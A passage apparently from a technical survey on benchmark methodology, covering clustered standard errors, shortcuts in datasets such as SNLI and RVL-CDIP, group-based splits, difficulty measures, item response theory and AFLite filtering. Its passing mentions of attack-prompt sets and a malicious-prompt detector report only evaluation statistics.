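n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For example, if 1,000 questions come in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the test is as precise as one with about 182 independent questions. That number rises to 526 if the correlation is 0.1 and falls to 100 if the questions in each cluster are exact copies, with a correlation of 1. For a model that scores 80%, treating all 1,000 questions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of ±2.5 points, but the correct interval with a correlation of 0.5 is ±5.8 points.

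Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks. MGSM contains school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, and its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. Effective sample size falls with the square of this ratio, so MGSM's 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, so the effective sample size was only about a ninth of the number of questions. But on RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Results on questions about the same passage aren't always strongly correlated, so an evaluator needs the models' answers as well as the list of passages to know how redundant a test is.

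The same correction applies to paired comparisons of two models, where its size depends on how similar the differences between their scores are within a cluster.

Clustered standard errors are less reliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On small tests with clustered questions, the clustered intervals were also too narrow. For these cases, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods that model the variation between clusters directly.

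Sometimes nobody knows in advance which questions are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts whose numbers were close. They applied this to four sets of prompts that test whether an attacker can make a language model misbehave. People often write such prompts as variations on a known weakness. Depending on the set and the model, the usual method overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

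These factors probably shouldn't be applied to other benchmarks. Llewellyn and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, Pythia and Mamba, each with 2.8 billion parameters. They also assumed that a model is equally likely to fail on every prompt in a cluster, and counted each cluster as one independent prompt. If the prompts in a cluster differ in difficulty, the true overstatement is smaller.

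One of the four sets also shows how repetition can shift the average. Its prompts try to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal. When each prompt counted equally, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time on Mamba and 21% on Pythia. When each automatically generated cluster counted equally, the gap shrank from ten points to one or two, depending on how Llewellyn and colleagues represented the prompts. With clusters people had identified by hand, the success rate was higher on Pythia, at 23%, than on Mamba, at 20%. On the other three sets, using the automatic clusters changed the averages by three points or less.

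An evaluator can instead delete similar questions, as in SMART filtering, a selection method covered in a later section. Deleting them saves computing time but won't make the results more precise, since even a near-copy adds a little information.

Entire benchmarks can also repeat one another. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged scores from six benchmarks, and Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimated how many independent measures these amount to. They divided the variation in the scores into independent directions and calculated the effective number of measures as 1/Σλₖ², where λₖ is the share of the variation along direction k. This equals 6 if six directions have equal shares, and 1 if one direction accounts for all the variation. The result for 4,576 models was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average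 counted much the same ability twice. Their questions need not be alike, though, because strong models may tend to do well on both.

### Shortcuts that training and test data share

The depot's camera from the first section estimates a parcel's weight from the size of its box, so it will pass any test drawn from records in which big boxes are heavy. A random split cannot expose the problem because size predicts weight equally well in the training and test sets. Removing duplicates does not help either, because the problem can occur even when every parcel is different.

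In natural-language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which is right about 33% of the time. But on SNLI, a large benchmark for this task, such a model gets 69% right, according to *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020). *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that on six of ten datasets, hypothesis-only models did significantly better than always choosing the single best label, and suggests word choice and grammaticality as possible causes. Someone asked to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" may well write "Nobody is playing music". If enough writers do this, a model can often predict the label from the word "nobody" without seeing the premise.

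This result shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much other models use it. RoBERTa, a language model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 92.6% on SNLI in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), so it must have used the premise for at least some of its answers. We can't tell how many answers it got from the hypothesis alone.

A low score for the hypothesis-only model doesn't prove that a test is good either. *Adversarial NLI* introduced a harder benchmark on which such models do poorly. But in the last two of its three rounds, RoBERTa, trained only on the new data, got about 43% right, at most two points more than the hypothesis-only model. The new examples offered less of a shortcut, but they were also so hard that having the premise barely improved RoBERTa's accuracy.

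#### Identification codes in RVL-CDIP

Larson and Leach measured how well a shortcut predicts the label and how much it raises the score. The shortcut was the identification codes that parties to the tobacco lawsuits stamped on documents, which appear on about 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, perhaps because they came from the same files. A classifier given only information about the codes, such as their position and digits, labelled 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with 6% for guessing.

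When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, seven image models that had trained with the codes lost 3.1 to 4.8 points of accuracy, and Donut, another document model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP didn't show this general decline, so erasing the codes had not made most pages harder.

However, when they also erased the codes from the training pages and retrained the seven models, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.0 points below the original level. Without the codes, the models learned to use other features of the page. So although the codes predicted the label well and the original models depended on them, the codes raised the score by at most one point.

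The codes also don't explain why the same models do badly on other documents. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them newer and many never printed on paper. The seven image models were 22 to 28 percentage points less accurate on these than on the RVL-CDIP test. The new pages weren't especially hard, since SigLIP 2, which was not trained on RVL-CDIP, classified 93% of them correctly but only 54% of the RVL-CDIP pages. Training without the codes did not help the image models much, and made several of them slightly worse.

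Correcting the training labels helped more, raising the models' accuracy on the new pages by 10 to 16 points. The models were still 9 to 20 points less accurate on those pages than on the corrected RVL-CDIP test. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from missing variation, since almost all of the pages in RVL-CDIP are old paper scans from a single industry. Anyone choosing between Donut and SigLIP 2 by their RVL-CDIP scores would have picked Donut, which got 79% of the new pages right, 14 points below SigLIP 2.

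#### A detector of malicious prompts

The way developers combine datasets can also create a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a study from the security company Zenity, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content and attempts to hijack an AI agent. The data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

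Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, it was 0.912. The classifier scored the harmless prompt higher in about one pair in 250 when the sources were familiar, and in about one in 11 when they were unfamiliar.

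Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. A prompt's format may be enough to predict its label, for example if all the emails in the training data are harmless.

To find out which features depended on the source, Fomin compared the weight the classifier gave each feature with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn, and took the smallest ratio of the new weight to the old one. If this ratio is near 1, the feature predicts malicious prompts whichever datasets are present. A ratio near zero or below it marks the feature as a shortcut, meaning that its usefulness depends on a particular dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

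The 0.912 may slightly underestimate the AUC on new sources because it combines scores from separately trained classifiers. Their scales may not match, which can put pairs in the wrong order. Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem, and it also fell, by between 1 and 25 points on the six datasets with their own test sets. It fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the drop was not limited to datasets with a single label. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore the source, but none closed the gap.

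### Removing duplicates and splitting by group

The simplest remedy for duplicates is to delete them, but a search for exact copies will miss many. DiverseVul, a dataset of program functions with security flaws, had already been searched this way. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in its test set still had a copy in the training set, mainly because the earlier search treated functions with different spacing as different. Looser searches also miss some duplicates. According to Larson and Leach, the usual fingerprints for finding similar images would not match two order forms with different entries.

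Shuffling the data into new splits doesn't help. Larson and Leach found that 35.4% of RVL-CDIP's validation pages have duplicates in the training set, almost the same share as for the test pages. This suggests that duplicates occur throughout the collection, so any random split would put many pages in the training set and their duplicates in the test set.

A better approach is to group similar examples first, then assign each whole group to either training or testing. Leis and Ma put two cheese photographs in the same group if the files were identical or if each of two 64-bit image fingerprints differed by at most two bits. They kept only one photograph per group for each cheese. When they checked the split with a looser threshold, they found that at most 49 test images (0.9%) had a near-identical image in training.

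Raising the threshold from two bits to six increased the largest group from 131 images to 617, because image A can resemble B and B can resemble C even if A and C are quite different. A loose threshold can therefore combine different photographs into one large group, while a strict one leaves near-duplicates on both sides of the split.

Biological molecules can share ancestors, so there is often no clear line between a duplicate and a relative. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark for RNA 3D Structure-Function Modeling*, Wyss, Mallet and colleagues (2025) link any two RNA molecules whose similarity is above a chosen threshold. They keep each connected group whole when they split the data, so no test molecule is more similar to a training molecule than the threshold allows. On a task about where drugs bind, stricter thresholds lowered the score when duplicates were left in. After they removed the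 duplicates, the advantage of a random split was much smaller, and across their tasks it was no longer clear-cut. Deduplication may therefore achieve much of what a similarity-based split does.

Neither method deals with shortcuts, though. Every page in RVL-CDIP could be unique and still have a code that reveals its type. To expose a shortcut, an evaluator needs examples in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. Erasing the cue works when someone knows what it is. Holding out an entire source, as Fomin did, can reveal shortcuts that nobody has identified, but only if they differ between sources. If big boxes are heavy in every available dataset of parcels, holding out one dataset won't reveal whether the camera has learned to rely on size.

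### When a strict split is harder than use

Wyss and colleagues describe the lower scores from stricter splits as more realistic, which is true if the model will mostly be used on unfamiliar cases. Many models won't be. For example, a company that sorts its own paperwork receives invoices from the same suppliers every month, and many of those invoices will match a template in the training data. Removing all such pages from the test would make it harder than the work the model will do.

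ResNet-50's accuracy was about 97% on pages with a counterpart in the training data and 88% on the others. If half of a company's pages resemble ones in the training data, these figures imply an accuracy of 92%, and if a tenth do, 89%. Reporting the two accuracies separately would therefore be more useful, because readers could weight them for their own mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases.

Holding out a whole source raises a similar problem if that source contains the only examples of a certain kind of attack. The test then measures whether a detector can recognise a kind of attack it has never seen. That's reasonable for a detector that will face new attacks, but it is likely to underestimate how well the detector handles known ones.

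It can be hard to tell whether a strict test is more realistic or just harder. One example is PrimeVul, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities that Ding and colleagues built because older datasets contained many duplicates and wrong labels. They removed the duplicates, labelled the functions more carefully, and split the code changes by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing. Models therefore have to find newer flaws after learning from older ones, as they would in practice.

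StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul, an older dataset, but 3% on PrimeVul. F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When Ding and colleagues trained the model on PrimeVul instead, its PrimeVul score rose to 18%.

Duplicates can explain only part of this fall. About 13% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had an exact copy in training, so even if StarCoder2 had found all of these from memory, most of the vulnerable functions it found must have had no exact copy there. A model could also score well on BigVul by learning to reproduce its labelling errors, since an earlier manual check had found that only 25% of its "vulnerable" labels were correct. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, so a larger share of an equally good model's alarms will be false,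 which lowers its F1.

PrimeVul also has a stricter test, in which a model sees a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately and has to classify both correctly. The two versions are near-duplicates that share at least 80% of their text, but their correct answers differ, so testing on the second adds information. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs and called both harmless in 88%. Contrast sets, described in a later section, use the same idea.

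Newer models have also done poorly. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 200 of these pairs. The models got both functions right in 7% to 18% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25%, but this comparison is unfair to the models because guessing would also get both functions wrong in another 25% of pairs, which the models rarely did. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the percentage of pairs with both wrong from the percentage with both right, so that guessing scores zero. On this measure, the models averaged between 4 and 11 points across six benchmarks. They usually gave the same verdict on both versions, which suggests that they were mostly responding to the text the versions share.

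This weakness matters because a developer who has just fixed a flaw wants the tool to stop flagging the code. But the test also leaves out information that a real tool could have. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection which found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other parts of the program call them. Even an expert might not be able to spot such a vulnerability from the function alone. A model that can read the whole program could therefore do better in use than its score on the pairs suggests.

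StarCoder2 also did poorly on a measure that doesn't use the pairs. Ding and colleagues limited false alarms to 0.5% of the harmless functions, which is closer to what a developer would tolerate, and counted how many vulnerable functions the model missed. After training on PrimeVul, it missed 90%, though here too it was given each function without the rest of the program.

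## Measuring how hard an example is

Researchers have to estimate an example's difficulty because they can't observe it directly. One model's answer is weak evidence, since the model might get an easy question wrong by bad luck or a hard one right by guessing. Researchers therefore use a model's internal scores, the answers of many models, a model's behavior during training, or people's responses.

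### Distance to the boundary

It is easy to say how far a 21 kg parcel is from a 20 kg threshold, but an image classifier's boundary is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions, and finding the nearest point on it takes a long search. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Challenging Benchmark for Low-Resource Learning*, describe a common shortcut. Let f(x) be a score that is positive for one answer and negative for the other, so that the boundary is where f is zero. With more than two classes, f can be the gap between the two highest class scores. For a small step r away from x,

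f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · r,

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f changes with each feature of the input. The shortest step that makes the right-hand side zero runs along the gradient, and its length is

margin ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

If the score is 3 and changes by 1.5 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 3 / 1.5 = 2 units away. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but for other classifiers it gets less accurate as the distance to the boundary grows. For example, if f(x) = x² − 400, which has a boundary at x = 20, the estimated distance is 0.98 instead of 1 for x = 21, and 8.3 instead of 10 for x = 30.

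This measure doesn't need a label, but it needs the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. An example far from the model's boundary on the wrong side also counts as easy. Wang and colleagues use the size of the gradient alone as a rough substitute, reasoning that f has a limited range. But an input with a score of 0.1 and a gradient of 1 is as close to the boundary as one with a score of 0.9 and a gradient of 9, and the gradient alone would make the second look nine times as hard.

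### Loss and confidence

A model's loss on an example is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the labeled answer. The loss is 0.1 if p is 90%, 0.7 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Measuring difficulty this way takes one run of one model, but it relies on the label, so a mislabeled example will often look very hard.

Confidence measures don't require the correct label. The simplest is the highest probability the model gives to any class. Another, called DeepGini, is 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more classes. These measures are popular with developers who have many unlabelled inputs and can label only a few, since low confidence suggests where the errors are.

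A language model's uncertainty about each successive word is a poor measure of difficulty, because a model can know an answer and be unsure how to phrase it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, instead reworded each mathematics problem in seven ways and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers agreed. Qwen3-8B correctly answered the original version of one problem with a complex number, but on the rewordings it answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. Only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed, so the inconsistency, or share of pairs that disagreed, was 0.81. This is similar to measuring a margin, with rewordings in place of small steps.

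#### Uncertain but right, confident but wrong

Confidence is a good guide to difficulty only if a model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model is wrong but confident, or right but unsure. They studied eight methods for finding inputs that a network probably gets wrong, on five image datasets with two networks each. Each method could select 10% of the test images, and its score was the number of errors it found divided by the most it could have found. On the original images, selecting those where the network gave its top class the lowest probability scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.14 for random selection.

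Hu and colleagues then altered images by changing their contrast and brightness or adding blur and noise, and kept those that the network still classified correctly but with very low confidence. On three of the datasets, the top class had to have a probability of at most 50% and lead the next by at most one percentage point. They added as many of these images as a method was allowed to select. The average score fell by 52%, and the score for selecting images by lowest top probability fell from 0.70 to 0.09, worse than random.

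In another test, Hu and colleagues added images that the network got wrong with high confidence, above 95% on four of the datasets. Selecting images by lowest top probability or by DeepGini found none of these errors, while random selection found 9%. They report that scores fell by 40% on average, but this is probably too high, because the comparison uses original scores of 0.93 and 0.76 for two of the methods, while an earlier table in the same study gives 0.47 and 0.25. With the earlier values, the average fall is closer to 25%.

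Both tests are close to a worst case, because the added images were made to defeat confidence measures and there were enough of them to fill every selection a method was allowed. On ordinary images, the simple methods found several times as many errors as random selection. But a developer can't tell from confidence alone how many confident errors a dataset contains, so it makes sense to label a random sample as well.

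### The share of models that fail

A more direct approach is to give the question to many models and count the failures. For M models,

failure rate = (1/M) · Σ 1[model j is wrong].

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) gives a general standard for measures of difficulty. If we draw two examples and a model at random, the model should do better on the example with the lower difficulty score as often as possible. We can apply this standard to a simple measure, the average error of a group of models.

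Measuring difficulty by the share of models that fail an example requires a label and many model runs, and the result depends on which models are used. Bao and colleagues divided eight language models into two groups of four and compared the groups' failure rates on 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The rank correlation between the groups was 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.52 on the other. With only eight models, the measure is also coarse because it can take only nine values.

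An example's measured difficulty also depends on the prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, asked 15 small language models the same questions with different instructions and different orders of the answer options. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation between questions that would reappear under another prompt. With a single prompt, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, so at least a third of the apparent differences in difficulty came from the prompt.

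### How early and how steadily a model learns an example

Developers who train their own models can also track how the model's answer to each example changes during training. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly after its second and third passes through the data, wrongly after the fourth, and correctly from the fifth on. It has forgotten the image once and learned it for good at the fifth pass. Networks tend to learn easy images early and never forget them. Other scores average the loss over training, or the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable wrong class. EL2N, a popular score, measures the size of the error in the predicted probabilities after a few passes.

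These scores can distinguish between examples that a fully trained network gets right with almost equal confidence. However, they require labels and at least one full training run, which most people who evaluate large language models can't carry out.

One training run isn't enough either. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. When they averaged scores over five runs and compared the results with another five, the typical image moved by 3% to 10% of the ranking, depending on the score. When they divided the images into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% switched halves. The harder images generally varied more, which makes it difficult to identify the hardest ones reliably.

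Li and Ni measured the reliability of a single run on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, as 0.58 for EL2N and 0.84 for a score based on how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), so averaging five runs would raise EL2N's reliability to about 0.87.

### Usable information

Usable information measures how much the input helps a particular kind of model to find the answer. A developer trains one model normally and another with every input left blank, so that the second can learn only how common each answer is. For each example,

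usable information = log₂ p(answer given input) − log₂ p(answer given blank).

In natural-language inference with three equally common labels, the blank model gives the correct label a probability of 1/3. If the normal model gives it 90%, the input provided 1.4 bits of usable information. If the normal model gives it 10%, the value is −1.7 bits because the input lowered the probability of the correct label.

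Unlike the loss, this measure doesn't make an example look easy merely because its answer is common, but it still counts a shortcut as information. If the word "nobody" reveals that a hypothesis contradicts its premise, the example will look easy. One fix is to give the second model the hypothesis instead of a blank, so that the difference shows only what the premise adds. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) points out that the measure also takes a lot of computation and reflects one class of models rather than the task itself.

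### Human measures

The easiest human measure to obtain is disagreement between annotators, since many datasets already have several labels per example. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to rate the difficulty of criteria for judging medical papers, on the stated assumption that a criterion people disagree about is imprecise and therefore harder to apply. But disagreement can't distinguish a difficult question with a definite answer from one that has no single answer.

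*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) measures an image's difficulty by how many of six people misclassified it, which gives seven levels. Almost all of the networks beat people at the high levels, but this was partly inevitable because people's accuracy on the top level is zero by definition. A fair comparison would need a different group of people from the one used to set the levels.

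Viewing time gives a finer scale. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, showed people photographs for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. They followed each photograph with a patterned image to interrupt visual processing, then asked the viewer to choose among 50 kinds of object. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most people recognise it. The researchers collected 200,382 judgments of 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed in people's homes.

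Most of the images were easy by this measure. ObjectNet was about as hard for people as ImageNet, although it is much harder for models. However, only seven people saw each image at each duration, so one person's answer can change the result. Mayo and colleagues also cropped the photographs around the object, which removed the clutter that makes some scenes hard to interpret.

Human measures of difficulty don't always agree. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between experts' ratings of multiple-choice questions and how students did on them.

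### Item response theory

Failure rates are hard to compare if different models answered different questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. In its one-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

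A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Here are the chances for three models and three questions.

| Model | Ability | Question 1 (b = −1) | Question 2 (b = 0) | Question 3 (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 27% | 12% | 5% |
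| B | 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Expected failure rate | | 35% | 50% | 65% |

If all three models answer every question, the expected failure rates rank the questions correctly by difficulty. But suppose question 1 is from an old benchmark that only A and B were tested on, and question 3 is from a new one that only B and C were tested on. The expected failure rate is then 50% for both, although question 3 is two units harder. Item response theory can correct for this because B answered both questions, which puts the two questions on the same scale.

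In practice, nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. If the abilities are already known, the best estimate of b is the value at which the models' chances of success add up to the number of models that succeeded. For instance, if only C gets a question right, the estimate is about 1.1, because the three models' chances are then 4%, 25% and 71%, which add up to 1.

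The estimate would also be 1.1 if only A, the weakest model, got the question right. Sun and colleagues prefer item response theory to failure rates because difficulty should depend on the ability of the models that fail or solve a question. The one-parameter version doesn't achieve this when every model answers every question, because it then ranks the questions exactly as failure rates do.

#### Adding discrimination

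The two-parameter version does take account of which models succeed. It gives each question a discrimination a, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Two questions can have the same difficulty, b = 0, but different discriminations, such as 2 for a steep question and 0.5 for a flat one. Model A then has a 2% chance of answering the steep question correctly and a 27% chance on the flat one. Model C has a 98% chance on the steep question and a 73% chance on the flat one. A group of weak models would therefore fail the steep question more often, while a group of strong models would fail the flat one more often.

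A question has negative discrimination if weak models tend to get it right and strong models tend to get it wrong. This may mean that the official answer is wrong. Some programs, including the one Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, don't allow negative values, so an evaluator who wants to find such questions needs a version that does.

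The extra parameter makes the estimates less stable. Programs often fit aθ + d and then calculate difficulty as b = −d/a. If d is −0.2, b is 0.4 when a is 0.5, but 20 when a is 0.01. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single question with near-zero discrimination can dominate the average difficulty of a whole subject. The calculations can also fail on large datasets. Qu and colleagues found that a standard program didn't reach a solution on four of six benchmarks with data from 2,211 language models.

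Both versions also assume that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a benchmark that mixes adjective order with logical deduction. They may not be worth the extra work, either. *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026), which evaluates a test for computing students, notes that two simpler statistics usually work as well on real data: the share of people who get a question right, and the correlation between success on that question and the total score. These are a reasonable place to start if every model has been run on the full benchmark.

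### Which questions tell most about a model

Item response theory also shows how much a question can reveal about a model's ability. Suppose two models differ in ability by a small amount ε. Their chances of success differ by about ε times the slope of the curve, and a single answer has variance P(1 − P). As in the formula for comparing two models, the number of answers needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap. The information in one answer is therefore

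I = (slope)² / [P(1 − P)].

In the two-parameter version the slope is aP(1 − P), so

I = a² · P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, is largest when P is 50%. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, so about 25 questions that a model gets right 99% of the time provide as much information as one that it gets right half the time.

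The formula gives the same result if we swap P and 1 − P, so a question that a model gets right 1% of the time is exactly as uninformative as one it gets right 99% of the time. A test of questions that every model fails would therefore be as useless for comparing those models as a test that they all pass. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes, the estimated difficulty of such questions also goes to infinity, because no finite value fits a question that every model fails or every model passes. Still, an unsolved question may become informative when better models arrive, while one that every model passes probably won't.

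A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. Adding this floor to the formula moves the point of highest information to a 68% chance of success.

Many questions in real benchmarks provide little information. On three of the safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the vast majority of questions provided very little information about a model of median ability, and a small number with high discrimination provided most of the information. Adaptive tests, described in a later section, therefore choose questions near each model's level.

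Such calculations depend on the estimated difficulties, which are uncertain. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares the usual ranking of questions by information with one that averages over the plausible difficulties of each question. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for models at the 25th percentile of ability. At the 75th percentile it was −0.40, so questions ranked higher by one method tended to rank lower by the other.

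### Do the measures agree?

The table gives rank correlations from three of the studies. Where there are two values from Bao and colleagues, the first is for HARP and the second for E2H-AMC.

| Measures compared | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different scores for training images, averaged over runs | Kwok and colleagues | above 0.6 for every pair |
| One model's inconsistency under rewording, and other models' failure rate | Bao and colleagues | 0.53 and 0.56 |
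| One model's uncertainty about each word, and other models' failure rate | Bao and colleagues | 0.24 and 0.26 |
| Failure rate of eight models, and human difficulty labels | Bao and colleagues | 0.35 and 0.54 |
| Difficulty from item response theory, and number of reasoning steps | Kordi and colleagues | −0.08 on MATH, 0.49 on GSM8K |

Difficulty scores agree most when they all come from training the same kind of network. Kwok and colleagues found that one underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among such scores. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because several of the scores are calculated from the same predicted probabilities. Much of the remaining disagreement may be noise. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.64 between EL2N and the fluctuation score when each was measured in a single run, and estimated that it would be 0.88 without the noise.

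Changing the network design does affect the scores, though. For most of the scores, Kwok and colleagues could tell which of two designs had been used from the values for only eight carefully chosen images. Those images were visibly harder than the ones whose scores stayed the same.

Agreement between models and people is weaker, and noise doesn't seem to be the main reason. Correcting for noise, using the agreement between the two groups of four models, raises the correlations with human labels only to about 0.43 and 0.56. Kordi and colleagues, who estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, conclude that different things are hard for models and for people. Some of their human measures are weak evidence for this, since the length of an answer or the number of steps in a solution may not reflect how hard people find a question. Qu and colleagues found better agreement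 on MATH-500, where the median estimated difficulty generally rose with the level people had assigned, with exceptions in geometry and algebra.

Mayo and colleagues could explain about half of the variation in how hard people find photographs by combining three measures taken from networks. Someone looking for images that people will struggle with could use these measures to narrow down the candidates, but would still have to show them to people.

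## Selecting hard examples from an existing pool

The simplest way to get a harder test is to keep only part of an existing dataset. An evaluator can rank the examples by one of the measures from the previous section, but must then decide which to keep. Removing the easiest examples produces a very different test from keeping only those a model gets wrong, and the hardest examples in a pool often make a poor test.

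### AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples whose answers are too easy to predict. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed it in *WinoGrande* for a benchmark of common sense. Online workers wrote the benchmark's sentences, in which the reader has to work out what a word refers to. In one, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can choose the balls just by matching "exciting" with "loves", since both words are positive. If many workers write sentences like this, models can use the pattern as a shortcut.

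The procedure, with the settings for WinoGrande, is as follows.

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data (6,000 problems), then discard that part.
2. Use the model to convert each remaining problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Pick 10,000 problems at random, train a linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and record its predictions for all the other problems. Do this 64 times.
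4. Score each problem by the share of its recorded predictions that are correct.
5. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, ignoring any with a score below 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 problems reach 0.75, or too few are left to train on.

This reduced about 47,000 problems to 12,282 in about 70 rounds. Even that many rounds take little compute, because the embeddings never change and linear classifiers train quickly. But the scores become less reliable as the pool shrinks. At the start, each problem is outside the training sample in about 50 of the 64 runs, so its score averages about 50 predictions. By the end, it averages only about 12, so chance has more influence on which problems are removed.

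Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain what AFLite approximates. Let S be the set of examples we keep, and R(S) the accuracy we can expect from a classifier that trains on a random part of S and predicts the rest. The ideal would be the set with the lowest R(S) among all those above some minimum size, but there are far too many sets to try. However, R(S) is an average over the examples,

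R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ p(i),

where p(i) is the chance that a classifier trained without example i predicts its label. Removing the examples with the highest p(i) therefore lowers R(S). The remaining values then need recalculating, because a classifier can no longer learn a pattern once most of the examples that show it are gone. Repetition made a clear difference on SNLI, the natural-language inference benchmark from an earlier section. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after a single round of filtering with one model, and 62.6% after the full procedure had reduced the data to the same size.

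To check that AFLite removes shortcuts, Le Bras and colleagues built a dataset with known shortcuts. The points lay in concentric rings, which no linear classifier can separate, but three quarters of them also had extra features that revealed the label. AFLite removed most of the points with these features. Linear classifiers then failed, while a classifier with curved boundaries could still solve the task.

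The table shows accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering with three kinds of embedding, from the weakest to the strongest.

| | Original | Filtered with GloVe-based embeddings | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo (older network) | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
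| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

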